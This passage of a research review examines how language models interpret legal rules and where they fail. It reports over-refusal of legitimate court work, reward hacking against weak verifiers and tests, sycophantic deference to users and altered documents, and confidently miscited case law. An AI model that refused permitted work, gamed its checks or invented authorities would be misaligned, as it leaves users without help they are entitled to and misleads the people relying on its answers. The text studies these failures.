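Models may match people's judgements less closely when the meaning of a single word is in dispute. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 open-weight models and GPT-4 on 138 scenarios based on insurance contracts. In one, a policy covers "car accessories", and the question is whether that includes a GPS device damaged in an accident. An earlier study had collected answers from 1,338 people. The researchers put the scenarios to the models in nine wordings, some of which differed only slightly, such as "no or yes" instead of "yes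 or no".

Small changes like these could lead to very different conclusions, and the models' answers were at best moderately correlated with people's. Nunes and colleagues found high correlations, and the difference is probably partly due to the cases, since a dispute over "accessory" has no detail like Joe's unruly dog to make the answer obvious.

Half of the cases in the stories about rules were easy in that way. A single wording could make a model seem to read rules more literally than it does, so anyone testing a legal model should ask each question in several wordings.

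### Broad and narrow readings by LLM judges

The models in these experiments judged people. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, studied models judging other models' answers, as they do in training. The researchers adapted 56 rules from the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, such as "minimize existential risks for humanity". Five open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families decided whether the AI's replies in real conversations, taken from a test set of 5,000, complied with each rule.

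The researchers asked each judge for a verdict three times: without guidance, with an instruction to read the rule narrowly (their counterpart to textualism), and with an instruction to read it broadly (their counterpart to purposivism). They kept the conversations in which the narrow and broad instructions led to opposite verdicts, and checked which one the unguided verdict matched to find the judge's default reading. All five judges leaned towards broad readings on average, but this varied by rule, and most of them read a rule against toxicity and racism narrowly.

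This is evidence against the idea that models read rules literally by default, but a broad reading isn't always the opposite of a literal one. A broad reading of "No Dogs Permitted" might cover Bill's monkey, while Derek needs a reading narrower than the words. In the dog statute, reading "keep" broadly hurts the tenant with the stray, but reading "rescue" broadly helps the tenant. The rules in this study are also vague principles without definitions or exceptions, so a literal reader had little to ignore.

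To measure disagreement between the judges, He and colleagues used entropy, applying the formula that Hou and colleagues used for citation diversity to the share of judges who gave each verdict. With logarithms to base 2, entropy is 0 if all five judges agree, 0.72 if they split four to one, and 0.97 if they split three to two. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one judge disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. This is less disagreement than it seems, since five judges who each departed independently from the common view 13% of the time would split in about half of conversations. But for two rules, the judges split in more than 85% of conversations.

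The researchers then tried 12 instructions on how to interpret a rule, using the five rules that had caused the most disagreement. For all five, disagreement was highest or nearly highest when they gave no instruction. If a developer asks an LLM judge to reward compliance with a statute without saying how to read it, the reward therefore depends on that judge's default reading, and another judge might reward a different one.

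### Whether strict rule-following is a fault

Posner and Saran don't treat GPT-4o's strictness as a success. Norton, a US bankruptcy judge, quotes their argument that judges can depart from a rule when following it would have bad moral, social or practical results. Posner and Saran add that GPT-4o decided much as the law students did, and that few people would think students better judges than professionals.

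The experiment shows that judges and students differ, but not that this difference is part of what makes judges better. Judges may be better than students overall because they know more law, assess evidence better and can run a courtroom, yet be worse at ignoring irrelevant facts. Also, a defendant with a sad story isn't necessarily the one the rule treats unjustly.

On the other side, Kolt and colleagues argue from democratic legitimacy that a decision-maker who sets the rule aside out of sympathy replaces the legislature's choice with their own. This assumes the legislature wanted the rule to apply without mercy, but some legislatures may draft general rules because they expect judges to soften them in hard cases.

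How a model should read rules depends largely on what the model is for. Posner himself stresses that human judges work within an institution, where courts form hierarchies and respond to one another. A chatbot has no such structure around it. If it quietly excuses the widowed tenant, she may rely on its answer and then face eviction. It would serve her better to say that she needed a permit and, separately, that her landlord or a court might be lenient. Formalism is therefore mostly a strength in a model that answers questions about statutes. Literalism is a fault on either view, because the literalist answer about the stray misstates the law and shows no mercy.

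### A test that varies the reward

None of these studies shows that rewards made a model rigid, because they compare finished models with people and don't vary how the models were trained. Posner instead attributes the rigidity to models learning from the "official story" of law, the formal reasoning in published opinions, which leaves out the judge's actual reasons. If he is right, the rigidity could come from the first stage of training, before any rewards are used. The summary of *Judge AI* attributes it to the model's architecture, but prompts could fail to change the behavior whether it came from architecture or training.

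Differences between released models don't settle the question either. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* reports an experiment with 158,388 decisions on whether to break a contract when a better opportunity comes up and compensation would cover the other side's losses. In the basic version, GPT-5 always advised breaking the contract, while Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9% of the time. Their developers used different rewards, but also different data, methods and guidelines, and any of these could explain the gap.

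A direct test could adapt the experiment proposed for recitation, training two copies of one base model on the same questions about invented statutes. One copy would earn points for a conclusion that follows from the words of the main provision. The other would earn them only if its conclusion also took account of the definitions, exceptions and purpose clauses. In most training questions, the words and the purpose would agree, as they usually do in practice, so the first copy's reward would look reasonable to a developer.

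The researchers would then test both copies and the base model on new statutes, using cases like the stray, in which the main provision conflicts with an enacted purpose or exception.

| Literalist answers after training | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| More common under the first reward only, while that reward rises | The reward caused literalism, which is reward hacking |
| More common under both rewards | Something that both runs share, such as the training questions |
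| As common as in the base model under both | Any literalism dates from earlier training |
| Less common under both | Both rewards helped the model to read exceptions |

The test would need two controls. The first is the stray case with subsection 4 deleted, which comes from the proposed test of judges. If a copy still outputs "no permit needed", it has learned to favor tenants rather than to read exceptions. The second is the widowed tenant's case, which would show whether a reward made the model more formalist without making it more literalist. Each reward would also need several runs and enough questions to distinguish a real change from chance. With 100 questions, a rise from 40 literalist answers to 48 could easily be random.

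## Refusal, deference and miscited law in released systems

Outsiders can't run a test like that on most released systems, because the developers of commercial chatbots and legal research tools rarely publish their training rewards. By testing the finished systems, researchers have still found some that refuse legitimate legal work, rely on false documents, or cite real cases for claims those cases don't support. Reward hacking could produce all of this behaviour, but so could safety training, missing knowledge or a search tool that returns the wrong documents.

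### Refusing harmless requests

A model over-refuses when it refuses requests it should answer. The two standard tests of this are XSTest, which matches safe prompts with unsafe ones of similar structure, and OR-Bench, which contains harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones. Refusing a prompt that the test's designers classed as safe is an error, so a grader only has to decide whether the model refused. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses OR-Bench's three labels (direct answer, direct refusal and indirect refusal) and counts both kinds of refusal as failures. A reply such as "This depends on the circumstances. Please consult a lawyer" might well count as an indirect refusal.

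Both tests ask whether a request is dangerous, not whether the law and the stated facts settle it. They therefore can't identify warranted abstention.

In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 open-weight models. On OR-Bench, the models refused between 0.26% and 40.70% of the harmless prompts. These rates were almost uncorrelated with how often the models gave unsafe responses to harmful prompts. A version of Qwen2.5 refused only 0.80% of the harmless prompts and gave unsafe responses to 0.16% of the harmful ones, so a model can be safe without over-refusing. Refusal rates were similar within a model family, which suggests that they depend more on the later stages of training than on model size.

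Many of those models are now old. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) reports that six production models nearly saturated the classic over-refusal tests in August 2026.

Criminal law is a harder case, because ordinary court documents describe violence and sexual offences. Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, tested four small models that a court could run on its own computers to keep case files confidential. They split the factual sections of 200 criminal judgments by the Swiss Federal Supreme Court into 1,652 paragraphs and asked the models to extract the key information. They then repeated the test, first telling the models that the user was legal counsel for a national supreme court. The table shows the percentage of paragraphs each model refused to process.

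| Model | English | English, with role | French | French, with role | German | German, with role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.8 | 69.0 | 12.5 | 23.4 | 25.6 | 28.5 |
| Apertus 8B | 1.4 | 3.9 | 1.1 | 19.3 | 0.8 | 2.5 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Llama refused more than two-thirds of the English paragraphs when users stated their role, as prompting guides often advise. On prompts from OR-Bench, a legal role significantly increased refusals for every model except Qwen3.

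Missing knowledge is an unlikely explanation, since Llama processed more than 80% of the English paragraphs when the prompt didn't mention a role. The researchers also supplied the text, so a faulty search wasn't the cause. Safety training is a more plausible explanation. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) describes how training a model to reject more harmful prompts can also make it reject harmless ones that look similar.

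It is less clear why a legal role makes a difference. The models may treat a claim of authority they can't verify as an attempt to get around their restrictions. But on the English OR-Bench prompts, Gemma and Apertus refused more often after the polite legal introduction than after a prompt that openly told them to ignore content restrictions.

Over-refusal can be a form of reward hacking if a safety reward gives points for refusing harmful requests and deducts none for refusing harmless ones. The fault would then lie in the safety reward rather than a fidelity reward. These tests can't show which part of the training caused the refusals.

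### Questions that have no answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models abstain when they should. It combines 20 datasets, with labels showing whether a model should decline each question. Reasons to decline include missing facts, false premises, unknown answers and information that may be out of date. For some mathematics and science questions, the researchers created unanswerable versions by deleting the details needed to solve them.

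Recall was the share of unanswerable questions that a model declined, and precision was the share of its abstentions that were warranted. Precision was generally high, so blanket abstention was not the main problem. Models more often erred by giving definite answers to unanswerable questions, and larger models were hardly better than smaller ones. None of the datasets covers law, and the models date from 2024 and early 2025.

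The results also depend on what counts as declining. AbstentionBench's definition includes responses that express uncertainty or caveats instead of answering directly. Under the labelling instructions that Franzone and colleagues used, any legal conclusion, even one with caveats, counts as an attempt to answer. "You probably needed no permit, but a court could disagree" might therefore count as an abstention under the first definition and an answer under the second.

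Kirichenko and colleagues also provide rare evidence about the effect of a known type of reward. The developers of Tülu 3, an open model, released versions from successive stages of its training. The stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers reduced abstention recall, as one would expect when abstaining earns no reward. This may be a side effect rather than reward hacking, because the same stage could also have improved the model's answers to answerable questions.

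Two models fine-tuned for step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than their counterparts without that training. They often gave a definite answer even after expressing doubt in their reasoning. Both were trained on examples of reasoning, not directly on a reward, so they may have copied the habit from the examples. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reported that reasoning models can internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems but fail to say when a problem is unsolvable.

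Unanswerable questions are probably common when people ask for legal help without a lawyer. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) points out that people may leave out a fact because they don't know it matters. The paper cites a study by Yang and colleagues in which models silently filled in missing details 41.1% of the time. If the tenant with the friend's dog didn't mention how long the visit lasted, such a model might assume a whole weekend and say that the tenant needed a permit.

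*Beyond Case Law* (2026) separates useful abstention from failure by testing models on questions about statutes with no documents, insufficient documents and every document they need. GPT-4o declined 14.90% of the questions when it had no documents. Declining can be sensible in that case, since a Qwen model that rarely declined gave false answers to 36.88%. But GPT-4o still declined 13.43% when it had every document it needed, so missing legal text seems to explain few of its refusals. It may have had trouble combining the documents, or its training may have made it cautious about legal questions in general. Another model adapted better to the documents, declining 54.38% of the questions when the information was insufficient and very few when it was complete.

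### Rewards for agreement

Sycophancy means shifting an answer towards what the user or another apparent authority seems to want. Sharma and colleagues reported in 2023 that human preference data favour answers that agree with the user, so a reward model trained on such data can learn to favour them too. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too agreeable. The company said that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that its changes together had weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy. Developers rarely link a released model's behaviour to its rewards in this way, but the episode concerned general conversation, not law.

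In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) deliberately rewarded agreement, using GRPO to train Qwen3-8B on questions with a planted wrong answer. Agreeing with the planted answer earned 1 point, contradicting it lost 1, and hedging earned 0.2. Confident language could add up to 0.5.

Sahoo then measured calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The measure, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts a model's answers into groups by confidence and compares the two in each group:

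ECE = Σ (n_m / N) · |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

Here n_m is the number of answers in group m and N is the total. If a model is 80% confident and right 70% of the time in every group, its ECE is 0.10.

Calibration did not collapse in the sycophantic model, despite the paper's title. The model's expected calibration error was 0.103, compared with 0.097 for the original, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.38). Accuracy also barely changed, from 55.6% to 54.9%. After a standard statistical correction, the sycophantic model's calibration error was 0.042, lower than the original's 0.060.

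The result doesn't show that rewarding agreement is harmless. The 1,000 test questions contained no planted answers, and a model could learn to agree with users while staying well calibrated when nobody suggests an answer. The training may also have been too weak. Before training, the model corrected the planted answer in two of three sampled prompts, so it had to unlearn a tendency to correct such answers.

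### When the supplied law is false

In legal work, the apparent authority can be a document rather than a person. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (Molfetta, Cocchieri et al., 2026) tested how models respond when given altered versions of the law. Its benchmark, LEGAL-LINK-EU, uses pairs of legal acts from EUR-Lex, the official database of European Union law. The database links the acts by seven kinds of relationship, such as one act repealing another, correcting it or extending its validity.

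A Gemini model wrote multiple-choice questions about the legal effect of these relationships, each with one right answer and three plausible wrong ones. The researchers used a GPT model to score the questions for legal soundness, relevance, the quality of the wrong options and the reasoning they required, and kept the instructions that produced the best scores. The final set has 1,127 questions on 880 pairs of documents dating from 1953 to 2025.

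The models answered the questions without documents, with the genuine documents and with altered ones. The altered documents had changes to details such as dates, exceptions or the relationship between two acts, so that the text pointed to a wrong answer without stating it. The instructions allowed the models to discount material that seemed misleading. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly.

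| Model | No documents | Genuine documents | Altered documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 43.7 | 79.8 | 17.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 50.1 | 86.1 | 20.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.7 | 68.0 | 31.8 |
| Mistral 3 14B | 53.4 | 87.3 | 19.5 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 53.9 | 88.4 | 13.7 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6 | 92.5 | 13.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5 | 97.5 | 14.0 |

With the altered documents, every model except Llama scored below the 25% expected from guessing, so the documents led those models to wrong answers rather than just confusing them. Gemini's accuracy fell from 70.5% without documents to 14.0% with altered ones, which means it switched from a right answer to a wrong one on at least 56% of the questions.

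Molfetta and colleagues call this citation sycophancy, but the models may just have applied the text in front of them. A faithful reader given an altered version of the dog statute could not detect the change. With real EU law, a model can compare the document with what it remembers. But the models' memories were unreliable. Without documents, they answered only 44% to 71% of the questions correctly. Trusting the document is usually the better policy, as the scores with genuine documents show.

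Errors on partly altered documents are better evidence of a fault, because the genuine passages might contradict the false ones. When the researchers altered only 20% of the text, GPT-OSS 20B answered 35.7% of the questions correctly, compared with 88.4% with genuine documents and 53.9% with none.

The researchers conclude that larger models are more easily misled, but comparisons within model families don't support this. The two GPT-OSS models scored almost the same with altered documents, and the larger Qwen model did slightly better than the smaller one. GPT-OSS 120B lost more correct answers than the 20B version, but only because it started with more. Across families, Llama did best with altered documents and is much smaller than GPT-OSS 120B, which did worst. But Llama also gained the least from genuine documents, so it may be less influenced by any document.

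With altered documents, Gemini and the two GPT-OSS models scored lower on legal questions than on medical ones, but the other four models scored lower on medical questions. The study still presents the weakness as more severe in law than in medicine.

Training rewards could contribute to this behaviour. A developer might reasonably reward answers that agree with the supplied documents. This would help when the search works but do harm when it returns false or outdated text. It is unknown whether such a reward contributed here.

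### Citing cases from memory

A model without any documents has to cite from memory. *LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) tested 21 models this way with about 24,000 questions based on 1,000 US judicial opinions. In the main task, the model reads a short description of a client's problem and has to list the cases cited in the underlying opinion. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had an average F1 of 6.80 out of 100.

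The researchers also calculated a "misleading answer rate", the share of low-scoring answers (40 points or fewer) that name a specific case or citation instead of declining. It was above 94% for 20 of the 21 models and 89% for GPT-5 mini.

These figures don't mean that the models invented 94% of their citations. An opinion may cite a dozen or more cases, and a model that named three relevant cases the opinion didn't cite would score 0 and count as misleading. The instructions also encouraged the models to name cases by telling them to act as legal research experts and list the relevant authorities.

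In a separate test, the researchers told three models not to guess if they were uncertain. Llama 3.1 8B's misleading answer rate fell from 100% to 62.7% and Qwen3-14B's from 89.8% to 69.9%, while a Mistral model's barely changed. The share of correct citations stayed close to zero for all three. Missing knowledge therefore explains why the models couldn't find the right cases, but not why they named wrong ones instead of declining. Two of the three declined more often when told to, so the original instructions were partly responsible. Training that rewarded specific answers may also have contributed.

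The benchmark also includes a test for misapplied citations. The model reads a paragraph about a legal principle and has to say whether a named case supports it. In some questions, the researchers replaced the right case with a random one. Models scored between 67 and 96 out of 100, but the task can be very easy. In one example, the paragraph is about a Utah probate case, and the question is whether the user can cite a case about a Kansas hospital. The paragraph begins with the name of the correct case, so a model can answer by noticing that the names differ, without knowing what either court decided.

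### When the right authority is missing

Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, used a harder test built on CaseHOLD, a dataset of extracts from US court opinions. Each extract cites an earlier case, and the model has to choose that case's holding (what the court decided) from five short statements. The wrong options are real holdings with similar wording from other citations. Demir added a sixth option, "none of these", to the dataset's 5,314 test questions and replaced the correct holding with another similar one in 1,670 of them. Choosing a holding in one of those 1,670 questions is much the same mistake as misapplying a citation, because the holding is real but doesn't belong there.

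The study compares chatbots with "decision models", which give a probability for each option instead of writing text. TypeSafe says it trained its decision model, Jev, with rewards for probabilities that match actual outcomes, but it hasn't published the details. The table shows both kinds of error for some of the models.

| Model | Chose a holding when none was right | Chose "none" when a holding was right |
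|---|---|---|
| Jev (decision model) | 30.1% | 26.2% |
| d1-ultra (decision model) | 41.0% | 9.5% |
| pplx-decider (decision model) | 56.5% | 1.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions (decision model) | 60.8% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 67.1% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 81.1% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 85.6% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, before fine-tuning | 21.8% | 58.1% |

Qwen3-8B made the fewest wrong citations, but it also declined to answer more than half of the questions that had a right answer. A benchmark that counted only wrong citations would have ranked it first despite these refusals.

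Demir suggests that chatbots rarely decline because developers train and grade them on tasks that reward answering, while decision models learn to give accurate probabilities. The results support this only in part. Two of the four decision models chose a holding on more than half of the questions that had no right holding. Jev was the most cautious, but given one question with a right holding and one without, its probabilities rank the two correctly 78% of the time, compared with 89% for pplx-decider. Jev's caution therefore seems to reflect a general tendency to decline rather than a better ability to identify the questions it should decline.

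Combining two models reduced wrong citations. Gemini alone chose a wrong holding in 18.4% of the questions held back for this test. Accepting its answer only when pplx-decider agreed lowered this to 9.4%. But it also raised the share of questions that people would have to review even though the right holding was among the options, from 3.0% to 12.7%.

### Commercial legal research tools

Legal research tools search a database before they answer, which should reduce errors caused by missing knowledge. But Demir reports that Magesh and colleagues (2025) found that commercial tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. Vendors had marketed some of these tools as free of hallucinations.

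Magesh and colleagues count an answer as hallucinated if it cites a real source that doesn't support the claim. The misapplied citation to subsection 3 of the dog statute would therefore count as a hallucination, although the subsection exists. The study records incomplete answers separately, which matters because a tool could lower its hallucination rate just by declining more questions.

Demir cites *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), which found that the rate of hallucinated citations did not fall consistently across eight generations of ChatGPT models. GPT-5.1 produced them more often than the best GPT-4o release from mid-2024.

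A user who finds a bad citation in a research tool usually can't tell what caused it. The search may have returned the wrong source, or the model may have misread the right one. Training may also have rewarded the model for citing something in every answer, but vendors mostly don't publish the rewards they use in training.

### Invented and misrepresented authorities in court

*AI Hallucination Cases*, a database kept by the French lawyer Charlotin, records court matters in which someone relied on false material from AI. It distinguishes invented authorities, false quotations, and misrepresented real authorities. According to Demir, it listed 2,203 matters on 19 October 2026, 1,264 of them from that year. In 933 matters, or 42%, someone had cited a real authority for a proposition that it doesn't support. A matter can fall into several categories, so the other 58% is not the share with invented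 authorities.

Charlotin lists ten invented cases, one false quotation and seven misrepresented cases in filings that a lawyer prepared with ChatGPT for *Mata v. Avianca*, a well-known US case from 2023. In *Matter of Matos* (2025), a New York court publicly censured a lawyer. Charlotin lists three misrepresented cases and no invented ones in that matter, so a program that checked only whether each cited case exists would have found nothing wrong.

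Most of the examples concern case law, but the database also has a category for misrepresented "legal norms", which presumably includes statutes. Charlotin records two such misrepresentations in *Martin v. Hawaii* (2024), a case brought by someone without a lawyer. For *Coomer v. Lindell* (2025), Charlotin lists a research tool, Westlaw's AI, alongside ChatGPT, Claude and four other systems, but doesn't specify which system produced which error.

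Asking a model to correct its own work can leave errors in place. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a lawyer whose clerk had found invented quotations in a draft. The lawyer asked Claude to fix them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven quotations that either didn't appear in the cited rulings or misrepresented them, and fined the lawyer $1,000.

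The database has grown quickly since July 2025, when it held 206 matters (MPR News, 2025). More people may be using AI in court, and judges may be checking more carefully, so the growth doesn't show that models make more mistakes than before. Nobody knows how many filings with AI-generated citations contain no errors.

The share of misrepresented authorities may also be too low. A judge can discover an invented case by failing to find it, but has to read a real one to notice that it doesn't support the argument. On the other hand, some entries are based only on an inference that someone used AI. Lawyers misdescribed cases before chatbots existed, so a misrepresented case could be the lawyer's own mistake.

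## Rewards that check the application to the facts

A reward that catches misapplied law needs an independent way to work out what the law requires on the stated facts. Researchers have proposed turning statutes into programs that compute the answer. They have also tested models by changing the facts to see whether the answers change when they should.

### Turning a statute into a program

*Closing the Loop*, by Heydari and Leowald, proposes training a language model to translate statutes into formal programs. The reward depends on the quality of the program, not on the model's answers to particular questions. Running the program on the facts of a tenant's case then gives the answer.

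The formal language extends Catala, a programming language for law. Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021), in *Catala*, built it around the way statutes state a general rule and then exceptions, and found a bug in the official program for French family benefits. Its basic expression is

⟨e₁, …, eₙ | j := c⟩

The result is c if the condition j is true and no exception e applies. If exactly one exception applies, its result replaces c. If two or more apply, the program reports a conflict, which Heydari and Leowald treat as a sign of ambiguity in the statute. If no exception applies and j is false, the result is empty, which they treat as a gap. The dog statute might become

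⟨assistance dog in training: no permit, rescue: no permit | more than 24 hours := permit needed⟩

For the tenant with the stray, the rescue exception applies and the result is "no permit". For the friend's dog, no exception applies and the condition is false, so the result is empty even though the statute has no gap. The translator therefore has to add a general rule, not stated in the four-line statute, that tenants need no permit unless this expression gives a different result. The translator also has to decide how to handle a tenant who rescues a stray assistance dog in training, because both exceptions would apply and cause a conflict even though both excuse the tenant.

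The proposed training works as follows:

1. The model reads a provision and writes several candidate programs.
2. The kernel, a small checking program that contains no language model, tests whether each candidate is well-formed. For example, it would reject a program that compared a number of hours with a dog.
3. The kernel checks that every possible input leads to one definite result.
4. A solver searches for inputs that break stated constraints. If the constraint is that nobody needs a permit for rescuing an animal, and the model left out subsection 4, the solver would find a counterexample such as the stray at 30 hours.
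5. The system runs the program on test cases from legal commentary and compares the results with the known answers.
6. A well-formed program that passes the tests earns full marks, a well-formed program that fails them earns partial credit, and any other program earns nothing. GRPO then updates the model.

The article also suggests scoring whether the program's rules and exceptions match the statute's structure, and translating the program back into ordinary language to compare it with the original text.

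Heydari and Leowald propose this design and work through three legal examples, but they report no training run and acknowledge that they haven't compared the design with other systems. As evidence that it is feasible, they cite *Translating Tax Law to Code with LLMs* (Lorenzo, Pietromatera and Holzenberger, 2025), in which 88.8% of the Catala code that GPT-4.1 wrote for French tax law had valid syntax, though code with valid syntax can still state the wrong rule.

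### Where the verification stops

Heydari and Leowald call the reward "non-gameable in the relevant sense" because a sound verifier never rewards a program it can't certify. But the verifier certifies a program only against the tests and constraints people gave it. A program that always returns "no permit" is well-formed, gives one result for each input and satisfies the constraint about rescue. It also passes tests based on the friend's dog and the stray. It would fail a test with an ordinary pet but still earn partial credit, and GRPO would reinforce it if the other candidates in its group were malformed.

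The thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports this problem in computer programming. Training with GRPO against a formal verifier raised the verified reward from 2.2% to 58.1%, but the models exploited weak specifications.

Words with unclear limits are another difficulty. "Rescue", for example, may not cover a healthy dog that wandered in from next door. A language model would have to decide whether those facts count as a rescue, and the kernel would check only that the program used this decision correctly. In the article's example about the US Congress's power to regulate commerce, the model must rate five factors as "supports", "opposes" or "neutral" and justify each rating. The kernel checks that none is missing. A model that rated every factor neutral, with vague justifications, might well pass, which would be a formal version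 of blanket abstention.

The program may also settle a question that the statute leaves open. For the two-day visit, one program might add the hours together and another might count only the longest stretch. Both programs are well-formed and give a definite result. A program reports a conflict only if the translator noticed and included both readings, so a reward for definite results could discourage abstention when it is warranted.

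Finally, a model has to translate the facts into inputs for the program. If a tenant says she had the dog from 6 p.m. on Friday until noon on Sunday and the model enters 10 hours instead of 42, the program will apply the statute correctly, but to the wrong facts.

### Tax cases with computed answers

Tax law offers some evidence of how often these translations fail. The SARA dataset contains nine sections of the US federal tax code, lightly edited to remove ambiguity, and 376 invented cases. The answer is yes or no in 276 of the cases and an amount of tax owed in the other 100. People translated every section and case into Prolog, a programming language based on logic, so a computer can work out each answer.

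*Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) tested models on the 100 numerical cases. The models either answered directly or translated both the law and the facts into Prolog. A program that didn't run properly counted as no answer.

| Model | Direct: right | Direct: wrong | Prolog: right | Prolog: wrong | Prolog: no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
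| GPT-4.1 | 48 | 52 | 39 | 31 | 30 |
| o3 | 56 | 44 | 75 | 15 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74 | 26 | 38 | 10 | 52 |
| GPT-5 | 76 | 24 | 53 | 13 | 34 |

All four models gave fewer wrong answers when they wrote programs, but only o3 gave more right ones. Among the programs that gave an answer, GPT-5's were right 80% of the time and GPT-4.1's 56%. A program that runs can therefore easily contain the wrong law or facts, and rewarding a model whenever its program runs would not penalize these errors.

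Dou, Brena and colleagues (2026) used such data for training in *DeonticBench*. Their benchmark combines SARA with questions on airline baggage fees, housing law and immigration appeals. It has 6,232 questions, each with a reference program in Prolog. They trained a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters to write programs, using supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. The programs got better, but accuracy on the questions improved only a little. The researchers conclude that current reinforcement learning methods can't solve these tasks reliably.

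The main objection to rewarding correct outcomes is that a model can reach them without applying the law. About 94% of the questions in DeonticBench have only two possible answers, so a guess will often earn the reward. The benchmark's reference programs, which a language model wrote, have the same weakness. The researchers kept a program if it ran and its result matched the known answer, and they allowed two attempts. Random yes-or-no answers would pass this test 75% of the time. People also checked some of the programs.

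Amounts of tax are much harder to guess. Answering $0 every time gets only 5 of SARA's 100 numerical cases right. But developers can lose this advantage by accepting approximate answers. In *Solving versus Verifying* (Sadowski and Chudziak, 2026), GPT-5 mini's answers were within 10% of the right amount in 96.7% of cases but within 1% in only 87.9%. A reward with a 10% tolerance would give credit to some answers that missed a small deduction or used a slightly wrong figure.

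### Changing one fact at a time

A developer can make guessing less profitable by asking the same question with one fact changed. If the tenant minds the friend's dog for 30 hours instead of 10, the answer must change from "no permit" to "permit needed". If only the tenant's name changes, the answer must stay the same. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Changes Matter?*, define a measure for each kind of change:

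Invariance = E[1{f(x) = f(τ(x))}]

Change alignment = E[1{f(τ(x)) ≠ f(x)}]

Here x is the original case, τ(x) is the changed case and f gives the model's answer. Invariance is the share of irrelevant changes that don't change the answer, and change alignment is the share of relevant changes that do. If a model's answers required a permit at 10 hours but not at 30, it would have perfect change alignment, so a reward also has to check each answer against the correct one. Chen and colleagues use separate scores for correctness.

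The table shows how the four gaming answers would do on three such changes, if the reward checked only the conclusions.

| Behaviour | Rename the tenant | Friend's dog: 10 hours becomes 30 | 30 hours: friend's dog becomes a stray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blanket abstention | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Recitation | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Literalism | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Misapplied citation | Passes | Can pass | Can pass |

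Renaming the tenant catches none of them, because an answer that never changes will also stay the same when the name changes. Changing the number of hours doesn't reveal literalism, because a literalist model does apply the 24-hour limit. Only a change that makes an exception apply reveals it, so the pairs have to cover every exception in the statute.

The misapplied citation can survive all three changes. A model might write "subsection 3 exempts the dog" at 10 hours and "subsection 3 does not exempt the dog" at 30, and reach the right conclusion both times. If the statute were formalised as a program, a verifier could delete subsection 3, find that the result for the friend's dog doesn't change, and flag the citation as irrelevant. But this check would also flag a correct citation for the rescued assistance dog, because either exception is enough and deleting one doesn't change the result.

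How the reward combines the answers also matters. Suppose the test has four versions: the friend's dog for 10 hours, the same case with a new name, the friend's dog for 30 hours and the stray for 30 hours. A model that always answers "no permit" gets three of them right. If the reward is given only when all four are right, this model gets no reward, and random guessing succeeds one time in 16. But a model that applies the statute to the facts and is right 60% of the time on each version, independently, would get all four right only 13% of the time. In a third of groups of eight attempts, none would succeed, so those groups would give GRPO no training signal.

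### Making the altered cases

Changing one fact in a story can easily make another inconsistent. If a tenant is looking after a friend's dog and an edit makes the dog a stray, the tenant shouldn't still return it to the friend on Sunday. *PROSE* (2026) pairs Chinese criminal cases with versions that add a fact clearing the defendant. It instructs an LLM reviewer to check that the other material facts remain, that the new fact satisfies the legal defence and covers every charged act, and that it arises before or during the conduct. These are legal judgements, so the reviewer can also get them wrong.

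Numbers are easier to change. In *Reasoners or Translators?*, Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026) changed figures in SARA's tax rules, as well as figures in its cases by up to 30%. They made the same changes in the Prolog versions and recomputed the answers, so they didn't need experts to work out each one. New figures also prevent a model from relying on answers it memorised in training. The researchers found that such memorisation had inflated models' scores. Systems that translated only the facts and left the calculation to Prolog were less affected by the changes, but people had translated the rules for them. Translating the rules is one of the hardest steps in *Closing the Loop*.

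Altered cases can also test whether a model abstains when it should. Sadowski and Chudziak altered 91 SARA cases by either removing a necessary figure or adding a sentence that contradicted a stated fact. One altered case said that a couple filed their taxes both jointly and separately. The models could return an amount or decline to answer.

When a figure was missing, the six models declined to answer in 27% to 92% of cases and almost never gave the original answer. When the facts contradicted each other, the four most accurate models gave the original answer in 63% to 76% of cases. When asked only to check the facts, the same models flagged 75% to 83% of the contradictions, so an inability to detect contradictions doesn't explain most of these errors. Training that rewards answers might explain them, but the study examined only finished models.

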